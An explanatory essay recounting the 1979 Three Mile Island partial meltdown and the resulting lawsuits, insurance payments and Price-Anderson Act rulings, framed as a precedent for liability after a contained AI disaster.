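# The Three Mile Island lawsuits as a precedent for suing over a contained AI disaster

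## The accident and the lawsuits it produced

On 28 March 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, in the Susquehanna River downstream from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partially melted down. It was the worst accident at a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Some radioactive gas escaped, but the thick-walled building around the reactor held, and the large release that people nearby feared did not happen. The lawsuits went on for 24 years. Insurers paid people who had fled and businesses that had lost trade, and settled some early injury claims. About 2,000 people who said that radiation had given them tumours lost their cases because they could not prove how much radiation had reached them.

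A near-catastrophe is an accident that does limited harm but could have done vastly more had one or a few further safeguards failed. Tort law, under which people sue over injuries and losses, fits such accidents badly because it mostly compensates people for harm that has already happened. If a powerful AI system comes close to doing enormous damage but stops short, courts may one day have to decide what people can recover from its developer. The Three Mile Island cases are a long and well-documented record of how American courts dealt with that question for a nuclear reactor.

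### From a stuck valve to a melted core

A reactor core needs water even after its chain reaction has stopped, because the radioactive material left in the fuel keeps giving off heat for days. Without cooling, the fuel melts. The sequence of events below comes largely from *In re TMI Litigation* (1999), a ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania. The judges drew on government inquiries into the accident.

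At about four in the morning, several pumps in the non-nuclear part of the plant shut off. The turbine and generator stopped a second later, as designed. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, a relief valve opened, and the chain reaction stopped automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open for more than two hours, and cooling water drained out through it. The operators did not realise this because they took an unlit light on the control panel to mean that the valve had shut, when it meant only that the valve was no longer receiving power.

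Emergency pumps began forcing water into the core about two minutes after the accident began. The operators shut off most of that flow because they saw the water level rising in one tank and thought the whole circuit was filling up, which they were under orders to prevent. In fact, steam was forming as water escaped. *Three Mile Island* (Rubin and Beckjord, 1994), a review by two officials of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, singles out the decision to cut the flow as what made the accident serious.

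Within three hours, as much as two-thirds of the twelve-foot core was above the water, and parts of it had reached 3,500 to 4,000 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,900 to 2,200°C) or more. Fuel rods cracked. Nearly ten hours into the accident, hydrogen exploded inside the reactor building, which withstood the blast. The staff thought a malfunction had caused the spike on their instruments and learned of the explosion only the next day. Most of the radioactivity that escaped did so through an auxiliary building next door. Coolant carried it there through pipes, and the ventilation system released it, mainly as xenon gas with some iodine. The two sides in the lawsuits would dispute the doses for the next two decades.

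On 30 March the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The advice covered about 5,000 people, but more than 140,000 left, according to *Three Mile Island Unit 2*, a chronology by the local campaign group TMI Alert; other estimates are nearer 100,000. By then engineers had found a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor system and feared a second explosion, which later proved unfounded. The plant reached a stable state on 27 April.

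### How close it came

For several years nobody knew how badly the core was damaged. According to Rubin and Beckjord, the common view in 1979 was that the accident had mostly damaged the metal tubes around the fuel and had left the fuel pellets nearly intact. A camera first went into the core in July 1982. That inspection and later ones found that at least 45% of the core, some 62 tonnes, had melted, and that about 19 tonnes had run down to the bottom of the steel vessel that held it. The return of cooling water had not stopped the melting at once. A crust had formed around the molten pool, which kept growing beneath it for some 25 minutes until the crust broke.

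Eleven countries then paid for a study of how near the vessel had come to failing. In February 1990 its engineers cut fifteen samples from the bottom of the vessel, where the steel was less than 14 centimetres thick. They found that a patch about a metre across had reached roughly 1,100°C, perhaps for half an hour. Using standard assumptions about how fast the debris cooled, they also calculated that the vessel should have ruptured when the operators raised the pressure again, about five hours into the accident. It did not rupture, because the debris cooled faster than assumed. Water probably got into cracks in the debris and into a thin gap between the debris and the steel, though the data were too poor to confirm this.

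Rubin and Beckjord conclude that the vessel was sturdier than experts had thought, and they count it as a previously unrecognised safeguard. But its survival also depended on an effect that nobody had planned for and that the safety models of the time left out. That is a good reason to think the plant was lucky, even if the models predicted failure partly because they were flawed.

A ruptured vessel would not by itself have been a public disaster. The Third Circuit lists five barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world: the ceramic fuel, the metal cladding, the cooling water, the steel vessel with its pipes, and the containment building. In the accident, the first three failed and the fourth leaked through the stuck valve. The fifth remained standing after an explosion inside it. President Carter's commission, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 that even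 in a complete meltdown, it was highly probable that the containment and the rock beneath it would have kept in most of the radioactivity, though it could not be certain. The accident came close to breaking the vessel and less close to poisoning central Pennsylvania, but nobody has reliably measured how close it came to either.

The hydrogen bubble that frightened people in 1979 was not going to explode, and no one yet knew about the melted fuel at the bottom of the reactor vessel. The study of the vessel ended in October 1993, twelve years after insurers had set up the fund for the main economic claims. This timing is a problem for anyone who wants damages to reflect how close an accident came to disaster.

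### What a negligence claim needs

Negligence is the usual ground in American law for suing over an accident. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by falling below the standard of care the law sets, that the breach caused the plaintiff's harm, and that the harm is of a kind for which the law gives money, which lawyers call damage. If any of these four elements is missing, the claim fails.

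Under the test the Third Circuit set in 1995, people alleging radiation illness had to prove that the defendants had released more radiation than federal rules allowed (the breach), that they themselves had injuries (the damage), and that the radiation had both reached them and made them ill (causation).

In most accident cases, though, no regulation settles the question of breach, and a judge or jury has to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. Judge Learned Hand put the idea into algebra in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

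B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss.

An example with invented figures shows why near-catastrophes are a problem for liability law. Suppose a gauge showing a valve's true position costs $200,000 and would remove a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss, P × L, is then $1 million, five times the price of the gauge, so an operator who does without it is negligent. Now suppose the valve sticks, the last barrier holds, and the neighbours lose $20 million. The operator was negligent because it failed to guard against a $10 billion disaster, but it owes at most $20 million in compensation, and would owe nothing if the neighbours had lost nothing.

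Liability for the rare disaster itself gives an operator enough reason to buy the gauge only if the operator could pay the full $10 billion. Few companies could, and a federal statute, the Price-Anderson Act, caps nuclear operators' liability anyway.

The law can also make dangerous conduct expensive by punishing it. Punitive damages are money awarded on top of compensation for the plaintiff's loss, and they require conduct that was reckless or malicious, not merely careless. In February 1985 the federal trial court held that Three Mile Island plaintiffs could ask for them, even though Congress had meant the Price-Anderson Act to compensate rather than to punish, according to ELR's *In re Three Mile Island Litig* (1985). The Third Circuit reached the same result ten years later for people alleging radiation illness, according to ELR's *In re TMI* (1995). But a plaintiff ordinarily has to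 win some compensation before a court will award punitive damages, so the problem of missing damage comes back. Regulators and prosecutors don't need an injured plaintiff, but their penalties could be small. The NRC recommended a fine of $155,000 for the accident, which was the legal maximum, according to TMI Alert.

### Who sued whom

Residents and businesses sued first, starting on 9 April 1979, twelve days after the accident. By June they had joined in a single complaint with 67 named parties. *In re Three Mile Island Litigation* (Rambo, 1980) let the economic claims proceed as class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. Sylvia Rambo, the federal judge in Harrisburg who would handle most of the litigation, certified one class for businesses and one for individuals, both within 25 miles of the reactor, to claim for losses such as lost income, evacuation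 costs and lower property values. She refused most of a third proposed class, for illness and emotional distress, and left open as a common question only whether the plaintiffs should have medical tests to detect later illness. The two economic classes settled for money from a fund that the insurers financed in 1981.

Tourist businesses further away did worse in court. Shops, motels and a theme park around Lancaster and Gettysburg said visitors had stayed away, but Rambo (1982), in *In re Three Mile Island Litigation*, would not let them sue as a class. The defendants had agreed not to make these plaintiffs prove fault, so the dispute was over whether the accident had caused each business's losses, and the answer varied from one business to the next.

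The state of Pennsylvania and its municipalities sued for what the emergency had cost them. In August 1982 the trial court ruled that they could not recover those expenses or the property taxes they had lost, according to ELR's *In re TMI Litig. Governmental Entities Claims* (1982). ELR's *Pennsylvania v. General Pub. Utils. Corp* (1983) reports that on appeal the Third Circuit revived their claims for damages but upheld the dismissal of their claims for public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that the whole community shares.

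Claims of radiation illness were the largest and longest-running part of the litigation. The defendants settled a first group of injury suits in 1985. More than 2,000 other plaintiffs stayed in court, and the parties picked ten of them as test cases. In 1996 Rambo excluded most of their expert evidence on radiation dose and then dismissed the claims of all the plaintiffs. In 1999 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the ten test cases but held that she had been wrong to dismiss the other plaintiffs' claims with them. The ruling did little for those plaintiffs, and AP's *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say*, from December 2002, reports the end of the remaining 1,990 claims.

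The plant's operator, General Public Utilities (GPU), sued for the largest sums. It had lost a $700 million reactor after about 90 days of service. GPU sued the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, for $500 million, and the two settled in January 1983, during the trial. It also sued the NRC for failing to warn it of hazards and design defects, a claim that TMI Alert puts at $4 billion. The Third Circuit threw out that suit under a rule that shields federal agencies from suits over decisions the law leaves to their judgement, as ELR's *General Pub. Utils. Corp. v. United States* (1984) explains. The public recovered far less than GPU sought. The insurance pools paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

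A few plaintiffs sought court orders rather than money. The Susquehanna Valley Alliance, a citizens' group, asked for an order to stop the operator from discharging radioactive water into the river. A trial court said it had no power to hear the case, but the Third Circuit reversed that decision in March 1980, according to ELR's *Susquehanna Valley Alliance v. Three Mile Island Nuclear Reactor* (1980). Plaintiffs can seek such an order before any harm occurs, but they cannot claim damages until afterward.

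| Who sued | What for | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents and businesses within 25 miles | Lost income, evacuation costs, property values | Settlement from an insurers' fund | 1981 |
| Tourist businesses further away | Lost trade | No class action; a Lancaster County case was the last one open | 1982; all litigation over in 2003 |
| Pennsylvania and its municipalities | Emergency costs, lost taxes, public nuisance | Lost at trial level; appeal court revived the damages claims only | 1982; 1983 |
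| First group of injury plaintiffs | Illness and other injuries | Settlement | 1985 |
| More than 2,000 later plaintiffs | Tumours they blamed on radiation | Dismissal for lack of proof of dose | 1996; final in 2002 |
| GPU against Babcock & Wilcox | $500 million for the accident | Settlement during trial | January 1983 |
| GPU against the NRC | $4 billion for failure to warn | Barred on appeal | September 1984 |

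The dates in the timeline come from the court rulings, the NRC and TMI Alert's chronology.

- **March 1979:** The reactor partly melts down.
- **April 1979:** The first lawsuit reaches the federal court in Harrisburg.
- **March 1980:** GPU sues Babcock & Wilcox.
- **February 1981:** Insurers set up the fund for economic claims.
- **July 1982:** A camera gives the first view of the damaged core.
- **February 1984:** The company that ran the plant, a GPU subsidiary, pleads guilty to one criminal count in a case about falsified leak records from before the accident.
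- **October 1985:** The undamaged reactor next door restarts.
- **1988:** Congress creates a federal claim for nuclear accidents and applies it to Three Mile Island, which brings the injury suits together in one federal court.
- **1995:** The Third Circuit fixes the standard of care and allows injury plaintiffs to seek punitive damages.
- **June 1996:** Rambo dismisses the injury claims.
- **November 1999:** The Third Circuit upholds the dismissal for the ten test plaintiffs and revives the other claims.
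- **June 2000:** The Supreme Court declines to hear GPU's appeal against that revival.
- **May 2001:** The Third Circuit refuses to let the remaining plaintiffs bring in new medical theories.
- **December 2002:** The injury litigation ends. A suit by 17 Lancaster County businesses, among them the theme park, is still open.
- **2003:** The last of the litigation comes to an end.

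## How the Price-Anderson Act decided who paid and where claims were heard

More than twenty years before Three Mile Island, Congress decided who would pay for a reactor accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made nuclear operators carry insurance and capped what everyone involved could owe. Congress wanted to guarantee money for the victims of an unlikely catastrophe and to limit the liability that was keeping private companies out of nuclear power, according to *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study for a group of energy contractors. Congress had a large release of radiation in mind, so the Act was an awkward fit for an accident that nearly caused one.

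### Layers of money under one cap

The Act originally capped liability at $560 million. In 1957 private insurers were willing to sell $60 million of coverage, and the federal government promised the other $500 million. In 1975 Congress began moving the government's share onto the industry. After a large accident, every reactor owner in the country would have to pay an assessment, which the NRC set at up to $5 million per reactor.

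By March 1979 private insurers covered the first $140 million, according to the NRC. Rambo's 1985 opinion on punitive damages puts the federal share at the time of the accident at $85 million. That leaves $335 million for the assessments, which is $5 million for each of 67 reactors.

The $560 million covered all defendants together. Had the accident become the $10 billion disaster of the earlier example, the fund would have paid 5.6 cents on the dollar. Victims would have depended on Congress for the rest, which had promised in 1975 to review any such accident and take whatever action it thought necessary. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*, reasoning that a guaranteed fund, together with that promise, was a fair substitute for the right to sue a utility that might soon run out of money. A congressional committee had also considered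 which claims to pay first if the fund ran short, and favoured property damage, medical bills and lost wages over pain and emotional harm.

The accident never tested the Act's later layers of funding, because every payment came out of the first, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2005 briefing from the American Nuclear Society, a professional body that favours the law. Other reactor owners paid no assessments and the Treasury paid nothing.

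The 1988 amendments raised the maximum assessment from $5 million to $63 million per reactor, and inflation adjustments have raised it further. In its July 2025 account, the NRC counts 95 reactors in the pool. An owner pays about $1.1 million a year on average to insure a site with one reactor.

| Source of money | March 1979 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $140 million | $500 million per site |
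| Assessments on reactor owners | $335 million, at up to $5 million per reactor | About $15 billion, at up to $158 million per reactor |
| Surcharge if claims exceed both | None | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Federal government | $85 million | None guaranteed; Congress decides whether to add relief |
| Cap | $560 million | More than $16 billion |

In 2024, Congress extended the Act until 31 December 2065. The Act's fund is the only insurance for residents near a plant, because ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

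### One fund for every defendant

Channeling means steering all liability for an accident, or all payment for it, to one party or one insurance fund, regardless of who was at fault. Many countries channel the liability itself. Under the two main treaties on nuclear liability, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, only the plant's operator is liable to the public. Victims don't have to prove that the operator was careless, but they cannot sue the company that designed the reactor.

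The United States channels only the payment. Plaintiffs can sue anyone liable under state law, and the same cover protects every defendant. The American Nuclear Society points out that this spares claimants from pursuing several companies to get their money. Three Mile Island plaintiffs still sued many companies. The defendants in *In re TMI Litigation Cases Consolidated II*, a 1991 Third Circuit ruling, included the plant's owners and operator, the reactor's designer Babcock & Wilcox, and firms that had supplied engineering, maintenance or equipment.

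Both systems shield suppliers from the cost of harming the public, but the American one still allows a public finding about each company's conduct. A jury could have found that a valve maker's carelessness helped to melt the core, but the valve maker would not have paid the neighbours with its own money. Brown reports that Congress has repeatedly declined to remove this protection in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, at least for the Energy Department contractors he writes about.

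The Act's definition of public liability also excludes damage to property that is on the site and used for the licensed activity. GPU's claim against Babcock & Wilcox for the ruined reactor was therefore an ordinary commercial suit, outside the fund. The $500 million claim threatened the company far more than all the residents' claims did. The scheme didn't cover an owner's own losses, and after the accident the NRC began requiring separate insurance for cleaning up a damaged plant, now at least $1.06 billion per site.

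### When an accident counts as extraordinary

Under the 1957 Act, state law determined who was liable and for what. By 1966 Congress was worried that victims in some states would have to prove negligence while victims elsewhere would not. It did not want to write a federal law of nuclear accidents, so it took the narrower step of requiring operators and their suppliers to waive certain defences in advance, but only for claims arising from an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

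The NRC decides whether an accident qualifies, and no court can review its decision. The regulations require an accident to pass two tests.

The first test, in section 140.84 of the regulations, is whether a substantial amount of radiation escaped. One way to meet it is if someone off the site is projected to receive a whole-body dose of more than 20 rem. The rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological effect; 1 rem is 1,000 millirem, or 10 millisieverts. The regulations set separate thresholds for doses to particular organs and for contaminated ground.

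Under the second test, in section 140.85, people or property off the site must have suffered substantial damage. Either five people with clinical signs of radiation injury or $5 million of damage would be enough. A smaller total would also count if one victim lost $2.5 million, or if at least 50 people lost $5,000 or more each and the damage came to $1 million in all.

If the NRC makes the finding, claimants no longer have to prove negligence. Defendants cannot argue that a victim contributed to the injury or accepted the risk, and they lose some defences based on short time limits for suing. Claimants must still prove that they were hurt, that the accident caused the injury and how much they lost.

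The NRC opened its inquiry into whether the accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence in July 1979, partly because lawsuits were already pending. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned for a finding that it was, on behalf of five residents of Middletown, the town nearest the plant. A panel of NRC staff held a hearing in Harrisburg that November, where seven people spoke. On 16 April 1980 the commissioners ruled that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

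The NRC's *Determination* (1980) rests entirely on the first test. The staff tried to overstate the doses by imagining a person who always moved to wherever radiation was highest, for as long as the accident lasted, and then adding a generous margin for measurement error. Even so, the thresholds were 4 to 25 times higher than the upper limits they calculated. The highest dose any real person received was probably about 75 millirem, less than a two-hundredth of 20 rem.

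Lawyers for the residents and businesses proposed a worse case, in which a child at the site boundary stayed downwind throughout the 43 days when iodine escaped. They said the dose to the child's thyroid would meet the test. The commissioners answered that no child had been anywhere near the boundary and that they would not base a finding on a scenario so far from what had happened. That answer seems reasonable if the test is about radiation that people could really have received. But one commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, thought the thresholds themselves reflected an outdated and overly lax view of acceptable doses.

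The plaintiffs had a much better case on the second test. In *Statement of Class Action Plaintiffs to Nuclear Regulatory Commission Panel*, Berger and Hovis (1979) relied on a telephone survey of households within 15 miles of the plant. It estimated that people who evacuated lost about $16 million and those who stayed lost $3 million. The total was nearly four times the $5 million threshold, and the regulation expressly counted financial loss from appropriate steps to avoid exposure. The commissioners made no finding on this test. They said most of the evacuation losses had already been compensated, the other losses were hard to estimate, and Congress might not have meant to count damage that was not caused by a substantial release.

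The commissioners admitted that the accident had exposed a problem and promised to re-examine the rules. Their staff had questioned the assumption that an accident damaging enough to pass the second test would almost automatically pass the first. After Three Mile Island, the commissioners could imagine an accident that was even worse inside the plant and emptied the surrounding towns, but still released little radiation.

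The NRC spent twenty years considering whether to change its criteria and left them as they were. In 1985 it proposed three alternatives, two of which would have cut the whole-body threshold from 20 rem to 5. In *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (2000), Travers, the NRC's senior staff official, advised dropping all three. He argued that Congress had wanted defendants to lose their defences only after an exceptional event, and that 5 rem was close to the dose nuclear workers could lawfully receive on the job. The NRC then denied the 1979 petition, and Public Citizen protested both the denial and the delay in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000).

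A threshold of 5 rem would not have helped the residents, because it is still more than sixty times the probable highest dose. The statute itself requires a substantial release as well as substantial damage, and the NRC could lower the numerical thresholds but could not drop the requirement. The rules most favourable to victims therefore apply only when the last barrier fails badly. In a near-catastrophe that barrier holds, so victims have to prove fault under whatever law would have governed a minor leak.

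At first the refusal hurt plaintiffs less than it might seem. In the early injury cases, the defendants agreed that the court could assume they were at fault for the purpose of compensation, and disputed only whether the accident had injured the plaintiffs. The court planned to try injury and causation before fault, which also meant that a jury might never hear how the company had run the plant. But the more than 2,000 people who pressed radiation claims in the 1990s had to prove a breach. Even with a favourable finding in 1980, they would still have had to prove causation, the issue on which they lost.

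### State court or federal court

The 1980 decision also made it unclear where plaintiffs could sue. The court that hears a claim can affect the time limit, the procedure and the rules of evidence. Until 1988, the Act gave federal courts clear authority to hear claims from an accident only if the accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Rambo had kept the Three Mile Island suits in her federal court because she thought they arose under the Act, and neither side objected.

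In *Stibitz v. General Public Utilities Corp* (Seitz, 1984), 35 electricity customers more than 25 miles from the plant sued to recover rate increases imposed to pay for repairs and replacement power. Their claims rested on state tort and contract law, and the Third Circuit itself questioned whether they belonged in federal court. Judge Seitz held that they remained state claims even though the Price-Anderson Act might eventually affect who paid or which defences were available. Five years after the accident, the court dismissed the case for lack of federal jurisdiction.

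Two years later, in *Kiick v. Metropolitan Edison*, Seitz applied the same reasoning to people who alleged emotional distress, chromosome damage and, in one case, a stillbirth. These plaintiffs had a better argument for a federal court, since they said they had sued before the NRC reached its decision, when it was still reasonable to allege an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Seitz replied that an allegation was not enough, because Congress had given the question to the NRC, and there was no federal jurisdiction unless the NRC found that such an occurrence had taken place. Both sides had warned that victims would be left in limbo while the NRC decided. Seitz thought the danger small because victims could sue in state court in the meantime.

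The case had reached the Third Circuit as an appeal over punitive damages, and the ruling voided Rambo's 1985 decision allowing them. Suits that had begun in state courts went back there, the few that had begun in federal court moved there too, and plaintiffs kept filing new claims in the state courts.

In August 1988 the *Price-Anderson Amendments Act* moved all the Three Mile Island suits again. It created the public liability action, a federal claim for damages from any nuclear incident, extraordinary or not. Courts decide such a claim under the law of the state where the accident happened, unless that law is inconsistent with the Price-Anderson Act. Defendants could transfer pending state suits to the federal court for the district where the accident happened. Congress made these provisions retroactive, but not the higher liability cap, the new limit on punitive damages or the provision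 for evacuations.

The defendants promptly transferred to federal court the suits of 72 tourist businesses and about 2,000 people who alleged injury. The plaintiffs asked to return to state court, and they had a serious constitutional argument. Federal courts can hear cases that arise under federal law, but the plaintiffs argued that theirs did not, because a federal judge would apply the same state law as a state judge. In March 1990 the trial court agreed and held the transfer provision unconstitutional. The Third Circuit reversed that decision in July 1991, and the cases stayed in Harrisburg.

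This procedural victory for the defendants put all the claims before one judge, under federal rules on expert evidence. The injury claims eventually failed when she applied those rules to the evidence of dose.

The change ended the cases of 42 plaintiffs sooner. They had missed Pennsylvania's two-year deadline for personal injury suits and had filed in Mississippi, which allowed six years, as Scirica (1996) explained for the Third Circuit. This was allowed when they sued. But under the law Congress passed nine years after the accident, a public liability action takes its rules from the state where the accident happened. In July 1996 the court held that these rules included Pennsylvania's deadline, which made the suits late. The plaintiffs argued that applying the law retroactively denied them due process. McKee, who wrote the Third Circuit's 1999 ruling, recounts that the court rejected this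 argument because it considered the retroactive rule a rational use of Congress's power. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1997.

The 1980 decision may also have hurt these plaintiffs. A finding that the accident was extraordinary would have given them more time to sue, though whether that would have saved a particular claim depends on when the person learned of the injury and its cause.

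### Paying for an evacuation when nothing has leaked

In 1988, Congress extended the Act to cover one expense of a near-catastrophe, the cost of a "precautionary evacuation", which can happen without any release of radiation.

Under the definition, an event that is not itself a nuclear incident must pose an imminent danger of injury or property damage from radioactive material and cause people to evacuate. A state or local official with legal authority to start the evacuation must also have done so after reasonably deciding that it was necessary. Coverage includes the reasonable extra response costs of a state or its municipalities, the kind of expense for which Pennsylvania had to sue.

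This amendment comes closer than anything else in the Act to compensating people for danger rather than for harm, but it has limits. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for Congress (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), defines public liability as "any legal liability" that results from a nuclear incident or a precautionary evacuation. Under that wording, the amendment ensures that money is available if somebody owes evacuees compensation. It is less clear that the amendment makes anybody liable, because state law still supplies the rules of liability, and many states are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss.

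The flight from Three Mile Island would also have fit the definition poorly. Most of those who left had no official advice to go, so they might not count as part of an evacuation that an official began. The hydrogen bubble is another difficulty, because it frightened engineers but was never going to explode. An official could reasonably have ordered an evacuation because of it, but the statute also requires that the event "poses imminent danger". A court would have to decide whether it is enough that experts reasonably but wrongly believed there was a danger. If it is not, the cover is weakest in the false alarms where nobody has a radiation injury to sue over.

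## The claims that were paid

On 31 March 1979, nine days before anyone sued, insurers began paying families who had left their homes. As Rambo explained in 1980, the Price-Anderson Act lets insurers pay people straight after a nuclear accident without admitting liability, and the payments count towards anything those people later win in court. Nearly all the compensation that followed also came from agreements rather than verdicts. The payments therefore show what the insurers were willing to pay, which was sometimes more than the law clearly required.

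### Cash for evacuees

About 250 insurance companies shared the risk of covering American reactors through two pools. The pools had drawn up an emergency plan soon after 1957 but had never used it before the accident. Their officials testified in September 1979 about how it had worked, and their testimony appears in the Pennsylvania House of Representatives' *Three Mile Island Hearing* (1979). Claims staff opened an office in Harrisburg the day after the governor advised evacuation, bringing pre-printed forms and cheques. They also paid people at the evacuation centre in Hershey. State officials helped them get enough money in place by Sunday evening and asked local banks to honour the cheques.

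The office paid almost $12,000 on its first day and $167,286 on its busiest, 9 April, according to the American Nuclear Society. It had 51 claims staff at the peak.

Payments ranged from $10 a day for a child staying with relatives to $90 a day for a couple and one child in a motel. Only households covered by the governor's advice to pregnant women and preschool children qualified. The staff had only a crude map and took most applicants at their word for the first week or so, then began asking for documents. Some families returned money they had not needed, about $6,000 in all.

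The insurers later invited the same families to claim for lost wages. In total they paid about $1.2 million to 3,170 evacuation claimants and $92,000 in lost wages to 636 people. They rejected some 500 other claims because the governor's advice had not covered those households, but later paid several of them.

Most evacuees got nothing at this stage. According to the telephone survey in the *Statement of Class Action Plaintiffs to Nuclear Regulatory Commission Panel*, 144,000 people within 15 miles of the plant had left, and insurance had covered only $1.2 million of their $16 million in losses, or about 8%. The losses were mostly small, averaging about $111 per evacuee, and the 19,000 evacuees who lost pay typically lost $100.

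The quick payments soon stopped. A federal magistrate barred the insurers from paying anything except emergency help until the court had approved a procedure for paying other claims. By August, 113 businesses and 27 public bodies had submitted claims, and the insurers had neither paid nor rejected any of them.

### The settlement of 1981

Rambo approved two classes for the economic claims, and the defendants agreed to both. Rambo reasoned that the main questions were the same for everyone, namely what had happened, who was responsible and whether the losses were foreseeable, and that separate suits would have cost some people too much for what they stood to recover. The plaintiffs within 25 miles included a car wash, a skating rink and a racing association. Class members could claim for lost income, evacuation costs, and testing and destroying goods that might be contaminated.

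The two sides negotiated for nearly a year and signed a settlement on 17 February 1981. In May they posted 600,000 notices to class members, and Rambo entered final judgment on 9 September. The insurers provided $25 million, with $20 million for the two classes' economic losses and $5 million for a Public Health Fund.

Rambo estimated that about 80% of the claims were simple to prove. People who had paid for a motel or missed a week's wages could easily show what they had lost. The difficult claims came from businesses that blamed the accident for a long decline in trade. *Legal History of Three Mile Island*, a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, gives the number of claims as more than 15,000, so the average payment cannot have been much above $1,300. According to the same chronology, $110 million of claims for lost business and lower property values were still unpaid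 in March 1985. If those were claims on the fund, it could not have paid them in full.

The $20 million settlement would have roughly covered the households' losses alone. The survey had put those at $19 million within 15 miles, before subtracting the $1.2 million already paid. But the settlement also had to compensate businesses and people living 15 to 25 miles away, and the plaintiffs' lawyers took about $2.5 million of it in fees and expenses. The comparison is rough, because the survey's figures were preliminary and the lawyers who submitted them wanted to show extensive damage.

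The accident's cost was much harder to determine more than 25 miles from the reactor. Rambo looked at visitor counts for Lancaster County when tourist businesses there asked to sue as a class. The April count had fallen from 31,629 in 1978 to 14,550 in 1979, which seems to support the businesses. But the sharpest drop came in the summer, when petrol was short across the country, and fewer people came in April 1980 than in April 1979. The evacuation had visibly emptied shops near the reactor, but a Lancaster shopkeeper had to separate the accident's effect from the petrol shortage's.

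### Why the insurers settled

The insurers gave up a good legal argument by settling. Most class members had lost money without injury or property damage, and negligence law generally doesn't compensate people for that. Rambo later wrote that liability to these people had been "doubtful from the time these cases were filed". In August 1982, eleven months after the judgment, she held in a separate case that Pennsylvania law did not compensate such losses at all. Many residents might have got nothing if their claims had still been open.

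The insurers could not have known in 1981 that Rambo would rule that way. This was the first major nuclear accident to test the Act, and several legal questions were new. The insurers' position on fault was weak. Federal and state investigators had already examined the causes in detail, and Rambo thought the defendants would have struggled to deny that their staff or equipment was to blame. One of the first lawsuits by businesses had asked for at least $560 million, the Act's full cap.

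The price was also modest for the insurers. In September 1979 their pools had about $73 million in reserve and told state legislators that they expected the class action to cost far less. The settlement took about a third of that reserve. It removed the risk of a much larger award and spared the companies a trial about how they had run the plant. The insurers did not give these reasons themselves, but they are likely ones, and together they explain why a defendant might pay claims it had a fair chance of defeating.

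### The Public Health Fund

The $5 million for public health was meant to benefit people living or working within 25 miles of the plant, but none of it went to them directly. Under the settlement, the money could pay for better radiation monitoring, studies of the accident's effects on health, research on low doses of radiation, public education and evacuation planning. If the plaintiffs had won at trial, the court would ordinarily have awarded them damages and could hardly have ordered a programme like this.

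Rambo had to approve every payment. David Berger, the plaintiffs' chief lawyer, ran the fund with advice from a board of scientists, according to the Three Mile Island Public Health Fund's *The First Two Years* (1984). The insurers kept some influence over research into health effects, but they could not block a study on their own. A study of the accident needed the agreement of either the insurers' lawyers or an independent scientific adviser, Baruch Blumberg, unless a state advisory panel had approved it. General research on low doses of radiation needed the same agreement.

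By 1984 the fund had commissioned a design for a better monitoring system and reviews of the published research, including work on how much radiation had escaped. The injury suits were later decided on that question. In 1986, Three Mile Island Alert and local politicians asked the federal court to remove the fund's administrators, alleging nepotism and poor communication, but the court refused.

### The injury settlements of 1985

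On 6 February 1985, a county judge in Harrisburg approved settlements worth $3.3 million in 19 injury cases. A five-year-old boy received $1,095,000, and the other 18 cases averaged about $122,000 each. The insurers had already settled about 250 other claims, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million*.

People who believe that the accident made residents ill sometimes cite these payments as evidence. The insurers said at the time that they had made "an economic decision" and admitted no liability. Companies that settle usually say something similar, but the explanation is plausible. If an insurer sees a 10% chance that a jury will award $8 million to a badly disabled child, and expects a trial to cost $300,000, fighting the case costs $1.1 million on average. The insurer would then save money by paying $1,095,000, even if it thought it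 would probably win.

The defendants had other reasons to settle. AP noted that GPU was seeking permission to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, and pending suits by injured children would not have helped its request. That same month, Rambo ruled that plaintiffs could ask for punitive damages.

A payment of more than $1 million suggests that the insurers took seriously the risk of losing before a jury, but it is only very weak evidence that radiation had harmed the child. The judge approved an agreement between the parties and did not decide what had caused anyone's illness. No court tested the medical evidence in these cases the way Rambo tested the evidence of the later plaintiffs, who lost in the 1990s.

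### What it all came to

Published totals for the insurers' payments differ, mainly because some include legal costs. The known payments to claimants add up to slightly more than $40 million, close to the American Nuclear Society's figure of $42 million through 1997.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Evacuation costs and lost wages, 1979 | $1.3 million |
| Economic losses within 25 miles, 1981 | $20 million |
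| Public Health Fund, 1981 | $5 million |
| Injury settlements by 1985 (Three Mile Island Alert) | More than $14 million |
| **Sum of the payments above** | **More than $40 million** |
| All settlements through 1997 (American Nuclear Society) | $42 million |
| Insurers' expenses through 1997 (American Nuclear Society) | $28 million |

Two other figures conflict with the total for all settlements. AP reported that the first round of suits settled in 1985 for $25 million. Adding that would bring the sum above $51 million, well over the total, so AP may have confused the injury cases with the $25 million settlement of 1981. Three Mile Island Alert says insurers had paid more than $55 million in claims by 1989, a figure that probably includes legal costs.

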